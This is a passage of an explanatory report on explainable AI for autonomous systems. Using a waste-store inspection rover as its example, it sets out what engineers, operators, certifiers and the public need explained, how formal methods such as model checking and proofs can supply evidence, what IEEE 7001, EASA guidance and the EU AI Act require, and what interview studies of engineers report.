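# Explainable AI for autonomous decision-making: what explanations engineers need and how formal methods can supply them

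## Autonomous decisions, explanations and formal methods

An autonomous system chooses its own actions without a person approving each one. Examples include inspection robots, driverless cars and software agents that rebook flights, though people supervise some much more closely than others. Explainable AI is the study of how to make the reasons for such choices understandable. Formal methods are mathematical techniques for specifying a system or proving that it meets its specification.

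Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013) point out in *Verifying autonomous systems* that people who design or analyse ordinary software care about what it does and when. When software makes its own decisions, people also ask why it chose a particular action. Those asking often did not see the action, because organisations use autonomous systems in places too remote or dangerous for human workers, for jobs too long or repetitive for them, and where a reaction has to come faster than a person could manage. They may therefore have to rely on an explanation instead of direct observation.

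### The rover in the waste store

*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) describes a wheeled rover that patrols a store of low-level radioactive waste kept in steel drums. The rover takes a radiation reading at each of a series of waypoints so that people can judge whether the drums are intact. It has to keep a given distance from the drums and avoid areas of high radiation if it can. On the way from waypoint A to waypoint B, its software interprets a sensor signal as an obstacle, abandons the trip to B and heads for waypoint C. The rover is a worked example for a proposed design that was still unbuilt at the time of writing. The example is useful because it shows that people would have questions about an ordinary decision, even when nothing broke and nobody got hurt.

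The operator, who directs or supervises the rover while it works, would ask why it went to C instead of B in order to decide whether to step in. B still lacks a reading, and somebody may need to clear the aisle. A sentence and a camera image would probably be enough. Luckcuck and colleagues warn that more detail could delay the operator's decision at a critical moment.

An engineer, here meaning anyone who builds, tests, certifies, maintains or investigates the system, needs to know much more. They need to know which reading produced the "obstacle", which rule turned it into a change of route, whether the same software would divert again on the same reading, and whether any diversion could ever take the rover too close to a drum. The last question concerns every diversion the software could make. Similarly, in the design proposal, a nuclear inspector asks why the rover can't go to a waypoint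 that is too near a drum. The inspector wants an explanation of something that has not happened and ideally never will.

Members of the public who live near the store might ask whether the rover came close to damaging a drum, whether the skipped reading left a leak unnoticed, and who checks. A sensor log is of little use to them, but it may matter a lot to them that somebody independent has examined it. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC distinguish between audiences in a similar way in *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), where developers want explanations that help them find and fix bugs and users want to know how far to rely on the system.

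### What counts as an explanation

*In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) compares four slightly different definitions of "explanation" and merges them. In the merged definition, an explanation is a piece of information that contributes to a representative of a target group understanding a matter, in a given context and with a given goal. The wording "contributes to" is deliberate. One of the earlier definitions required the information to make any representative of the group understand, which is a lot to ask of a single message, since people usually reach understanding by going back and forth. Because the merged definition names a target group, one diversion can call for three explanations, each for a different group. The definition also allows the explaining system and the explained system to be different, so a verification tool can explain to an engineer, weeks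 later, what the rover did.

The core of this definition does not require truth. An explanation can leave an operator feeling well informed and still be wrong, so Leue and colleagues propose building correctness into the definition. The property that matters most to engineers is faithfulness, which means that the explanation matches the process that produced the decision. A justification gives grounds on which the action was acceptable, whether or not those grounds played any part in producing it. Suppose the rover turned for C because its battery was low, and there also happened to be a crate in the aisle to B. "There was a crate in the way" justifies the diversion but is unfaithful as an explanation, and an engineer who accepted it would not address the low battery. Conversely, a faithful explanation may reveal that the rover diverted because someone mistyped a threshold, which does not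 justify the diversion.

Explanations also differ in scope. In reinforcement learning, software learns from rewards which actions to take. The rule that picks an action for each state is called the policy, written π, so π(s) = a means "in state s, take action a". *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) reports a distinction between local explanations, which account for one choice of action, and global explanations, which describe the policy as a whole. The distinction also applies to systems that do not learn. The operator's question about the diversion is local, and the inspector's worry about drums is closer to global.

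The operator's question is also contrastive, meaning it has the form "why this action instead of that one?" The right explanation depends on the alternative. The obstacle explains why the rover chose C instead of B, but explaining why it chose C instead of stopping where it was requires mentioning its task of collecting readings. People often leave the alternative unspoken, so a system that is asked only "why?" may answer a different question from the one they meant.

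### From expert systems to learned models

Software that explains itself goes back to the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, which stored specialist knowledge as explicit rules and chained them together to reach conclusions. The medical system MYCIN let its users ask "How?" and "Why?". It answered "How?" with the proof trace, a record of the deductions behind the conclusion. "Why?" meant "why are you asking me that?", and MYCIN answered it from the list of goals it had yet to resolve. By the time Gilbert (1989) reviewed such systems in *Explanation and dialogue*, proof traces were known to be wordy and repetitive, to include internal arithmetic, and to follow the layout of the knowledge base even when that didn't suit the reader. Later programs edited the traces. BLAH, from 1980, removed whatever its model of the user listed as already known. Gilbert still judged that a proof trace may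 help a knowledge engineer debug the rules but has limited value for the typical user, because a reader can draw a general lesson from it only with prior knowledge of the rules that generated it. Questions of the form "why is X not true?" were harder to answer, because the trace held only the rules that fired and a failure has indefinitely many reasons, nearly all of them irrelevant to the person asking.

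The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) drew up its Explainable Artificial Intelligence programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021. By then, the technology to be explained had changed from hand-written rules, which could be printed, to machine learning. The programme slides, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017), name machine learning as the core technology of a new age of applications and describe its models as opaque and difficult for people to understand. They list questions a user would want to ask, including "Why did you do that?", "Why not something else?" and "How do I correct an error?" *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, by Gunning and Aha, gives the aim as systems whose learned models and decisions end users can understand and appropriately trust. Proof traces had served these users badly. An engineer who must certify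 or repair a system shares some of their questions, but appropriate trust is not quite what the engineer needs.

Many tools for explaining learned models use feature attribution, which scores each input feature by how much it contributed to the model's output. LIME and SHAP are two widely used methods. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of one input, records the model's output for each copy, and fits a much simpler model (typically a weighted sum) to the results. The weights are the scores. SHAP borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payout fairly among players. It treats the features as players and scores each one by its average effect on the output over all the orders in which the features could be added one by one. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) describes both methods as treating the model as a black box, using only its inputs and outputs. Applied to the part of the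 rover that labels camera images, either method could show that a dark patch in the lower left of the picture pushed the label towards "obstacle", which would help an engineer who suspects the patch is a shadow. The scores would not explain why an obstacle should lead the rover to waypoint C.

### Why a sequence of actions is harder to explain

A classifier computes y = f(x), one output from one input, and an explanation concerns that pair. For an agent, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, write down a trajectory instead:

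τ = (s₀, a₀, o₀, s₁, a₁, o₁, …, s_T)

Here, s is the agent's internal state at each step, a is the action it takes, and o is the observation it then receives. Success or failure belongs to the whole sequence, while the rover's turn towards C is a single action somewhere in the middle.

The rover's turn makes sense only in light of its goal of collecting readings, and a classifier has no comparable goal. According to *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025), an effective explanation of a learned policy should show which rewards the policy's actions are aimed at and over what time frame, and methods designed for supervised learning neglect this.

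In *From Actions to Understanding* (2026), each decision by an agent that runs on a language model depends on the entire history as well as the current observation. The same is true of simpler machines. If the rover had already visited C, it might have gone somewhere else when it met the obstacle, and a near miss at step 60 may result from a route it took at step 12. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* links this dependence to the difficulty of finding root causes after the event.

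Luckcuck (2021), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, notes that sensor input may be noisy and unreliable and that techniques for recognising objects are often statistical. "There was an obstacle" and "the software recorded an obstacle" are therefore separate claims, and if the aisle was empty, only the second can explain the diversion. Maps can also be out of date. If somebody moves a drum without updating the map, a route that was safe last week may not be safe today. Luckcuck uses the term "reality gap" for the difference between the models engineers have at design time and the world the system meets.

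Chaduvula and colleagues tried to measure how well attribution works given these difficulties. They began with a one-shot task, sorting job advertisements into IT and non-IT, and perturbed the data to see whether the same features stayed important. The feature ranking was stable for a simple linear model (rank correlation 0.86) and less so for a small neural network (0.61). They then took 50 runs of a language-model agent on airline customer-service tasks and had another language model flag faults in the recorded traces. One fault, losing track of the state of the task, appeared in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. (Those percentages fit 19 failures and 31 successes, but the paper's summary of results gives 22 and 28.) Finally, they trained a small model to predict success from the flags and applied SHAP to it. The SHAP scores ranked the faults sensibly across all the runs but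 could not show where or how any particular run had gone wrong.

The comparison is a little uneven. SHAP was used here to explain the predictor of success rather than the agent's own choices, and the flags relied on a language model's judgement. Still, the general point seems right, because a score for each input does not record the order of events.

In a survey of works published up to 2024, Saulières counted 176 that explain a reinforcement-learning policy as a whole, 90 that explain single actions and only 13 that explain a sequence of interactions. Saulières suggests that sequences have received little attention because of the influence of work on classifiers, which nearly always explains either one decision or the entire model.

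### Formal methods for a newcomer

Formal methods start from a requirement written as a specification, which is a precise statement, usually in logic, of what the system must or must not do. "Stay away from the drums" is too vague to be a specification, but "At every moment the rover is at least d metres from the nearest drum" is precise enough once someone has fixed d.

Because the rover acts over time, its specifications need temporal logic, which adds operators about time to ordinary logic. Take a run as a series of steps. "Always p" holds if p is true at this step and every later one. "Eventually p" holds if p is true now or at some later step. "p until q" holds if q becomes true at some step and p is true at every step before that. With these, a requirement on the diversion might read:

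always ( blocked → ( clear until atC ) )

The arrow means "if … then". "Blocked" means the software has recorded an obstacle on the way to B, "clear" means the rover is at least the required distance from every drum, and "atC" means it has reached waypoint C. The formula means that whenever the rover finds the way to B blocked, it stays at least the required distance from every drum until it reaches C.

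The "until" in the formula includes an "eventually", so the rover must reach C, and waiting safely in the aisle forever would violate the requirement. This may not be what the site needs, since something might block C as well. The formula also doesn't constrain the rover before it meets an obstacle or after it reaches C, so the engineers would need to add a separate "always clear" requirement. Much of the work goes into questions like these, and a proof can't make up for a specification that states the wrong requirement. Luckcuck describes writing specifications as the bottleneck for most formal methods.

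Model checking automatically searches every behaviour of a program, or of a model of it, to see whether a specification always holds. If it finds a behaviour that breaks the specification, it returns that behaviour step by step as a counterexample. For the rover, this might be a run in which the obstacle appears after the last wide turning place, and the turn towards C swings the rover closer to a drum than the limit allows. An engineer can read the counterexample as an explanation of how the requirement fails. The drawback is that the search can become very large. Thirty independent yes-or-no facts allow more than a billion combinations, so engineers have to simplify their models carefully to keep the number manageable.

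Theorem proving builds a proof in logical steps, usually with software carrying out many of them. It can cover infinitely many states, which helps when positions and speeds vary continuously. In a case similar to the waste store, cited by Luckcuck, Mitsch and colleagues proved that a ground rover will not collide with stationary or moving obstacles and keeps a sufficient distance from them. Their tool performed 85% of the proof steps automatically. However, theorem proving takes longer to learn, and its results can be hard to explain to people without a mathematical background.

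A runtime monitor checks whether a specification or an assumption still holds while the system runs. In one of Luckcuck's examples, researchers used a model checker to verify that an autonomous vehicle always keeps a safe distance from others. A monitor then checks whether another vehicle has come closer than the design-time model allows, and if so, the car enters a safe stop mode. A monitor uses some memory and processor time. It also checks only the current run, and if it relies on the same sensors as the rest of the system, their errors affect it too.

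Fisher and colleagues argue for verifying an autonomous system's choices rather than all of their real-world outcomes. For the rover, that means proving that it never picks a waypoint it believes to be too close to a drum. A belief here is a piece of information stored in the program, and it may be wrong. Their reason is partly practical, since no model of the real world is exact. They also compare the software with a competent person, whose behaviour people consider safe if that person used all the available information and made the safest choice they could see. This is a sensible approach for engineers because it separates faulty reasoning from faulty information. However, the rover could still go too close to a drum if its beliefs are wrong, so the proof may not reassure people who live near the store.

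The approach depends on a decision-making component that people can inspect, such as a program with explicit beliefs and plans. Neural networks are much harder to inspect, although researchers can sometimes compute an abductive explanation, a set of input values that guarantees the network's decision whatever the other inputs are.

### Explanations that come with evidence

An explanation comes with evidence when it includes a claim specific enough to be proved wrong, an artefact that supports the claim, and a way for someone else to check it. For example, the claim might be that the rover went to C because it had recorded an obstacle on the way to B. The artefact is then the trace, a record of the inputs, internal states and actions of that run. An engineer can replay the inputs through the same software, first unchanged and then with the obstacle signal removed. If the rover still heads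 for C without the signal, the explanation was wrong.

The inspector needs evidence that the software never selects a waypoint that its map places too close to a drum. No single trace can provide this, because the claim covers runs that nobody has recorded. Either an exhaustive search by a model checker or a proof can support the claim. Some tools also produce a certificate, a proof object that a smaller, independent program can check, so the inspector does not have to trust a large and complicated verifier. These results can then go into an assurance case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

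Chaduvula and colleagues propose a similar bundle for AI agents, called the Minimal Explanation Packet. It combines the explanation with the evidence behind it (tool calls, retrieved documents, snapshots of the agent's state) and signals of how reliable the explanation is. These signals vary a lot in strength. Replaying a run tests whether the behaviour recurs under the same conditions, while a stable attribution score shows only that the method gives consistent answers, which an unfaithful method can also do.

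No proof about the software can settle whether there really was something in the aisle between A and B. Luckcuck and colleagues suggest that the rover could give the operator a picture of the perceived obstacle along with its answer. If the picture is unclear, someone will have to send the rover back to look.

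## What standards and regulators require to be explained, and to whom

A standard or law that requires explanations is good evidence that somebody with authority recognised a need for them, but much weaker evidence that they help anyone. IEEE 7001-2021 is a voluntary standard on the transparency of autonomous systems from the engineering association IEEE. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft that became the standard. The draft sets levels of transparency for several groups of people. An assessor only has to check whether the feature required at a level is present, and does not have to test the explanation on a reader. A robot complies if it reaches level 1 for a single group, and level 1 for end users is a user manual. Winfield and colleagues warn that a bare claim of compliance would be misleading. They also list over-confidence as an unresolved problem,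 because an earlier study found that explanation tools made people too confident in a model.

Two European texts have more official standing. In March 2024 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published Issue 2 of its concept paper on machine learning, which is guidance for companies that will seek its approval. The EU's AI Act is binding law, although its main rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. One reason for the law, according to the European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, is that people often cannot find out why an AI system made a decision or took an action.

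### Who counts as needing an explanation

IEEE 7001 defines transparency as the transfer of information from a system or its designers to a stakeholder. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of an action or decision, and in a form meaningful to that stakeholder. This definition is closer to faithfulness than the one Leue and colleagues assembled. The standard reserves "explainability" for transparency that non-experts can use.

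The standard recognises five groups of stakeholders: end users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. It leaves out designers, manufacturers and maintainers because they are the people who apply it for everyone else's benefit. Winfield and colleagues mention that an engineer who repairs a robot needs to understand it better than a naive user does, but the standard defines no separate levels for that engineer. The drafters may have assumed that whoever builds a system can always understand it by looking inside, which is reasonable for hand-written rules but not for a neural network.

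EASA's concept paper separates two kinds of explainability. "Development and post-ops" explainability is for engineers, certification authorities and safety investigators, who want a deeper view of the design. "Operational" explainability is for end users, such as flight crews and air traffic controllers, who need to know how the system arrived at a result while they are working with it. A maintenance engineer who uses an AI tool counts as an end user. Job titles are therefore a poor guide to what explanation someone needs, and the same person may need a quick answer from a tool at one time and its full design history at another.

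The AI Act divides people by legal role. A provider develops the system or has it developed, and a deployer is the organisation that uses it. Providers must give deployers information, and deployers must pass some of it on to the people their decisions affect.

### Operators, passengers and bystanders

IEEE 7001 defines four levels above zero for end users of robots and leaves level 5 undefined. Level 1 is a manual that must describe how the robot will behave in different circumstances. Level 2 presents the same material as an interactive visualisation or simulation. Level 3 is a "why did you just do that?" function, and level 4 is a "what would you do if…?" function. The levels do not build on one another, so a designer may provide the simulation and leave out the manual.

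With a level 3 function, the rover's operator could ask about the turn towards waypoint C. With a level 4 function, the operator could ask before the patrol what the rover would do if something blocked the way to B, and plan around the answer. In 2021, Winfield and colleagues judged both functions to be beyond the state of the art in robotics. Language models have since made fluent answers easy to produce, but the standard requires honest answers, and fluency does not show whether an answer matches what caused the action.

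Bystanders get much less explanation. At level 1, people must be unlikely to mistake an autonomous system for anything else, and the system must identify itself when it begins an interaction. Later levels add warnings and information about the data it collects. People living near the waste store would learn that the rover is a robot with a camera, but not whether the skipped reading left a leak unnoticed.

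EASA wants operational explanations because, as AI-based systems take over more decisions, it expects end users to lose sight of the logic behind those decisions and work less effectively with the systems. It proposes to judge explanations by their understandability, relevance, level of abstraction, timeliness and validity. The most basic assistance systems need no special explanations because operating them is much like operating existing equipment, but systems one level above them do. EASA also notes that an explanation warning of a malfunction will not make the user trust the system more, which is surely the right outcome.

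Article 13 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The accompanying instructions must cover matters such as accuracy, foreseeable risks and, where applicable, the system's technical capability to provide information that helps explain its output. The phrase "where applicable" is significant because a provider could argue that its system has no such capability.

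Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that the people who oversee it can, as far as is appropriate, understand what it can and cannot do, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. They should also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

Article 86 gives people affected by a decision the right to obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies only if the deployer based the decision on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers uses such as hiring and credit scoring. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 excludes safety components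 of critical infrastructure, although Annex III lists them. Article 86 could therefore entitle a rejected job applicant to an explanation, but probably not a pedestrian knocked over by a delivery robot.

### What engineers have to be able to find out

A certifier working with IEEE 7001 starts with documents. At the lowest level, these include a technical specification and show how the designer verified the system (checked that it is right) and validated it (checked that it is the right system). Higher levels may require source code and everything needed to reproduce those checks, which gives the certifier much stronger evidence than a report that the system passed. For systems that learn, the required material includes the composition and origin of the training data.

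To show how designers might use the levels, Winfield and colleagues describe a fictional company that wants to sell robot vacuum cleaners to hospitals. Before designing anything, the company chooses a level for each group and writes down why. For certifiers it picks level 3, which adds a high-level simulation of the robot to the descriptions of the system and its validation. It decides that accident investigators do not need a log of the robot's reasons, because the robot has few behaviours and does not learn. Having to justify such an omission is probably one of the more useful parts of the exercise. The waste-store rover changes its own route, so its designers would find the same omission harder to defend.

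EASA sets nine explainability objectives (EXP-01 to EXP-09) for the applicant, the company seeking approval. The applicant lists everyone other than end users who needs explanations at any stage of the system's life, with their roles and expected expertise (EXP-01). It identifies what each of them needs (EXP-02) and documents the methods that will meet those needs, either for the learned component as a whole or for individual outputs (EXP-03).

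The explanations should support at least three goals. One is to strengthen the link between input and output, which for the rover might mean showing what in the camera image led to the label "obstacle". Another is to detect residual bias, which remains in the model after training. A third is the absence of unintended behaviours.

EASA's illustrative methods serve some of these goals better than others. For neural networks that process images, they include pictures of what the network's filters respond to, inputs that most strongly activate parts of the network, and saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affected an output. They also include local approximation, the approach behind LIME. These methods may well help with the link between inputs and outputs, and an engineer who looks through enough examples might spot a bias, but no collection of examples can establish that an unintended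 behaviour is absent. EASA expects better methods to emerge.

In the concept paper, EASA relies on learning assurance as well as explanations. Learning assurance is the process for showing that a learned component performs as intended, and EASA treats it as a prerequisite for explainability. EASA concedes that this process may still leave the inner design of a complex model insufficiently transparent.

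### Monitoring and recording

Engineers who investigate a failure need evidence from the run itself. Each investigator level in IEEE 7001 includes the ones below it. The last column applies the levels to the rover's diversion.

| Level | What the robot or its designers must provide | What an investigator could learn about the rover |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A device that records and plays back the situation around the robot | What the aisle looked like |
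| 2 | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and actuator outputs | Which reading came in and how the wheels moved |
| 3 | A log in an open or industry-standard format that adds high-level decisions | That the rover abandoned B and chose C |
| 4 | The reasons for those decisions | That it had recorded an obstacle on the way to B |
| 5 | Tools for visualising the log | How the events unfolded, without reading raw data |

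Level 4 is the first level at which investigators can start to learn from the record why a robot acted as it did. It is also harder to implement, because the logger needs access to internal processes that a robot's ordinary software interface would not normally expose. IEEE SA's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, which introduces the published standard, gives the example of driverless cars with simple event data recorders, whose data showed investigators what went wrong but not why.

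Several of EASA's objectives call for monitoring during operation. EXP-04 requires an indication of how confident the system is in its output. EXP-05 requires a check that inputs stay within the operational design domain, the conditions for which the applicant guarantees the component's performance. EXP-06 and EXP-07 require similar checks on the outputs and on the confidence level, and EXP-08 requires the applicant to record the results of all three checks. These checks are runtime monitors, in the terminology used earlier. If the lights in the waste store failed and the images became darker than any the engineers had planned for, the EXP-05 check should detect the change. An engineer could start from that result when investigating why the software reported an obstacle, though it would not fully explain the report.

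EXP-09 requires a means to record and later retrieve the data needed to explain the system's behaviour and its interactions with the end user. EASA distinguishes three uses for the data. The organisation that operates the system monitors whether it is using the system safely. The applicant looks for departures from expected behaviour, such as a gradual drift in the inputs. Official safety investigators reconstruct accidents and serious incidents to prevent more of them, without assigning blame.

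Recording should start automatically, no later than the system itself, and continue for as long as the system operates. For everyday monitoring, the data should show when a deviation happened, its type and severity, and the sequence of inputs and outputs during it. For accident investigators, the data should also show when communication or cooperation between the system and its user broke down, which may require recording voices or images of what someone did at a workstation. An airborne system needs memory that survives a crash, and every system needs storage that keeps its contents for long periods without power. The applicant must supply tools that convert the data into a form people can analyse.

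These recording provisions focus on inputs, outputs and interactions. Unlike level 4 of IEEE 7001, they do not explicitly require the reasons behind each decision. An engineer could sometimes recover the reasons by replaying the run, but only if the record is complete and the software behaves the same way again. Logging the reasons avoids this problem, but the drafters of IEEE 7001 debated whether to record a system's own interpretation of events at all, since it could introduce errors or bias. Keeping the raw inputs alongside the stated reasons seems safest, because an engineer can then check the reasons against the inputs.

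Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic recording of events over their lifetime, but it does not require them to record the reasons for their decisions. Under the 2024 text, providers and deployers must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months.

### What applies in December 2026

EASA has begun turning its guidance into rules. On 10 November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07. The terms of reference for the work, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, name Issue 2 of the concept paper as its basis. The proposal keeps explainability and human oversight as elements of the framework, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, and it classifies systems by their authority, with safety impact as a further criterion. The main change is that guidance for machine-learning applications becomes detailed specifications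 for all sectors of aviation. The proposal's full title, given in the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025), also includes acceptable means of compliance, EASA's term for methods it accepts as showing that an applicant meets a rule.

EASA explains in its summary that the proposal is also its response to Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act, which contains Articles 12, 13 and 14. The requirements of those articles would therefore reach aviation through the proposal. Article 86 is in a different chapter. In the slides *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, EASA representative Waller also shows some of the concept paper's objectives rearranged. Interaction with AI moves from ethics to explainability, and overreliance moves to human factors.

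Comments on the proposal closed in March 2026. In September, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA had yet to respond to them, and that a second proposal would apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. As of that report, the rules were still a draft. In the meantime, EASA can still apply the concept paper to particular certification projects.

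The draft covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper, which EASA (2026) opened for comment in June, covers more autonomous systems. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which uses explicit rules and logic) and "advanced automation", where the end user may be far away or absent. An operational explanation is of little use during a flight if nobody is there to read it, so the engineers' explanations and the recordings will matter more for such systems.

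The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which came into force on 27 July 2026, amended the AI Act to delay its rules for high-risk systems. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives the new dates. Rules for high-risk uses in Annex III apply from 2 December 2027, and rules for high-risk AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028. Articles 12, 13 and 14 follow those dates. Article 86 seems to apply from the general date of 2 August 2026, but the right it grants depends on a system counting as high-risk, so it may have little practical effect before December 2027.

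Missing standards were one reason for the delay. A company that follows a harmonised standard, one the EU has officially listed for this purpose, can presume it meets the corresponding requirements. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one such standard, and it covers quality management. Providers therefore still have to work out for themselves what makes an output interpretable enough.

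The Omnibus moved machinery, which would probably include the rover, further from these duties by taking it out of the AI Act's directly applicable high-risk rules. The Commission has until August 2028 to put equivalent safeguards into the separate law on machinery. Ståhl and Romani (2026) object to the change in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*. They imagine a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind some boxes. The driver gets no explanation, and the engineer has no record showing whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. The article is advocacy and its example is hypothetical, but Articles 12 to 14 would require both the explanation and the record.

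### Who gets what, and the place of formal methods

| Who | IEEE 7001 | EASA concept paper, Issue 2 | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators and other end users | Manual, simulation, "why?" and "what if?" functions | Operational explanations | Instructions for deployers, and the means to interpret, override and stop the system |
| The public | Notice that the system is autonomous, and information on data it collects | Not a listed audience | Explanations of some decisions based on Annex III systems |
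| Certifiers and authorities | Documents, up to source code and repeatable tests | Development and post-ops explanations | Technical documentation |
| Investigators | Logs, up to decisions and their reasons | Recorded inputs, outputs and interactions | Event logs |
| Developers | No levels of their own | Development and post-ops explanations | Mostly duties to inform others |

Of the three, only EASA's concept paper treats the developer as needing an explanation. Requirements for physical systems serve the public least, because the only individual right to an explanation covers decisions such as hiring and credit.

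None of the explanation requirements names formal methods as a means of compliance. IEEE 7001 specifies the kind of transparency required and leaves the technique to the designer. Articles 13, 14 and 86 name no technique, and the methods EASA lists under EXP-03 visualise or approximate a network. EASA has studied formal methods separately, with Collins Aerospace, as a source of evidence for learning assurance.

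Formal methods such as model checking and proof could still support EASA's goal of "absence of unintended behaviours", provided someone can specify which behaviours are unintended. A certifier could rerun a proof when repeating the designer's checks. EASA also reports that some applicants are moving back towards knowledge-based AI because of aviation's high safety standards. The explicit rules in these systems are usually easier to verify than a neural network.

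EASA (2026) suggested in a paper presented to aviation authorities in September that an AI-based tool may not need qualification (the formal process of showing that a tool is dependable) if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. A proof with a certificate seems well suited to this condition, since an engineer could use an AI system to find the proof and then check the certificate independently.

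## Interviews and workplace studies: what engineers ask

Standards and laws reflect what committees and legislators think people need explained. Researchers have also studied what engineers themselves need, mostly by interviewing them and occasionally by watching them work. The samples are small. Most interviewees build models that score or classify things, such as loan applications, and only a few work on vehicles or robots.

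### Explanations for debugging

An early study, *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* by Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2020), draws on interviews with about fifty people at about thirty organisations. About twenty of them were data scientists whose teams did not use explanation tools. The interviewers asked these data scientists how they developed models, what problems they had deploying them, and whether explainability would help. The last question was somewhat leading, but the deployment problems they reported seem real.

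Most of these data scientists struggled to debug models that performed poorly. They wanted to know why a model did badly on certain inputs, and where else it did worse than average. One had a model with 60 input features and wondered whether five would do just as well. Several worried about drift, where the data a model receives after release gradually stops resembling its training data. One organisation could already measure how far each feature had drifted, but wanted to know whether the drifted features had much effect on the output. In finance, where every model has to pass an internal audit, people wanted to check whether a small change to an input could cause a large change in the output, which would suggest the model is unstable.

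The other thirty or so interviewees came from about twenty organisations. Around half were research scientists or engineers, and a third were executives. The researchers asked them which explanations they had deployed and for whom. The most common readers were machine-learning engineers, who used explanations to see what a model had learned before releasing it. In five of the eight examples that Bhatt and colleagues list, the readers are machine-learning engineers, and in the other three they are loan officers, risk analysts and content moderators. The models perform tasks such as predicting loan repayment and detecting smiles, and none of them controls a vehicle or a robot.

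Feature attribution was by far the most popular technique, usually with Shapley values, the game-theory rule behind SHAP. Nobody had deployed a method that explains a model as a whole, though some had studied such methods. Not all of the demand came from engineers. One research scientist said that "higher-ups" had pushed explainability, and in some organisations it had become a formality.

The organisations generally judged an explanation by comparing it with what an expert in the field would have expected. If the two disagreed, engineers looked for a spurious correlation, a pattern in the data with no cause behind it. This is a sensible way to find bugs, but it tests whether an explanation is plausible, not whether it is faithful. Suppose the rover's image classifier reports an obstacle because of a shadow. A faithful explanation would point to the shadow, and it would look wrong to an expert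 because the classifier is wrong. An organisation that picks the explanation method that best agrees with its experts may end up with one that hides such errors.

### What machine-learning practitioners say now

For *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?* (2024), Habiba, Habib and colleagues interviewed 14 people at 11 companies, nine of them German. They recruited participants through their own contacts and referrals, and each interview lasted 35 to 55 minutes. Eight of the 14 were data scientists. Five worked in the car industry or for a supplier of AI for autonomous driving, which makes the study more relevant to autonomous systems than most.

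Their definitions of explainability varied with their jobs. Three described explanations as a debugging tool for developers. A safety expert in the car industry wanted people to consider explainability at every stage, from requirements and design to testing. Several used SHAP or LIME, and one gave customers "what if" explanations. In their table of each person's definition and practices, Habiba and colleagues recorded no standard practice for any of the five who worked on cars or driving, although one of them mentioned SHAP elsewhere in the interview.

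The most common difficulty, which ten people raised, was explaining a system to people without technical training. This suggests that engineers often want an explanation because a regulator, manager or customer has asked them for one. The safety expert doubted that end users would benefit from learning how an algorithm works internally and proposed giving them measures of robustness and performance that they could understand. Seven people complained that there was no standard approach, so they had to work out what to do for each project. Six struggled to understand the models themselves, for example when asked about predictions beyond the training data. Three worried about resources, such as the computing power needed to explain a large system that has to respond in real time.

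One data scientist, who worked on demand forecasting, said that some approaches "may not cover all corner cases" (unusual combinations of conditions). Safety engineers have to worry about corner cases that nobody has come across yet, and explaining individual decisions, however well, doesn't cover those.

More recent work supports this but does not establish what would help. In *Explainability for Embedding AI*, Weber (2025) surveyed software developers and found that they need more explanatory tools when building AI systems and that existing tools are inadequate. *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026), an interview study of engineers and product owners who work on news recommendation, cites an earlier study of an interface for debugging models, in which engineers needed different kinds of explanation depending on their background and task. It also cites evidence that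 data scientists often over-trust and misuse explanation tools. Developers' requests for more tools are therefore poor evidence that those tools would improve decisions.

### Cars and trucks

Chazette, Klünder and colleagues (2022), in *How Can We Develop Explainable Systems?*, asked 19 software professionals at seven companies to imagine working for a firm that wanted to build a self-driving car. Each drew a development process for making a system in the car explainable and talked through their reasons. All 19 recommended a user-centred process, which starts from what users need and tests designs on them.

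This may show that engineers think of explanations as something for customers, but the interviewers had already defined an explainable system as one that presents an explanation to an addressee, with the end user as the example. They had also handed out a list of practices from software engineering and human–computer interaction. After that introduction, few participants were likely to design a process around their own needs. The car was also imaginary, so participants didn't have to work out why a real one had braked.

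In *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability*, Habiba, Mauser and colleagues (2026) studied requirements engineering (RE), the work of finding out, writing down and checking what a system must do. They gave eight practitioners at Daimler Truck a case from their own company, a driver-assistance feature called Active Side Guard Assist, which detects people beside a truck. Five were development or product engineers, one was a safety engineer and two were researchers. Thinking aloud as they worked, the participants collected requirements for explanations, then wrote specifications, and finally checked the results.

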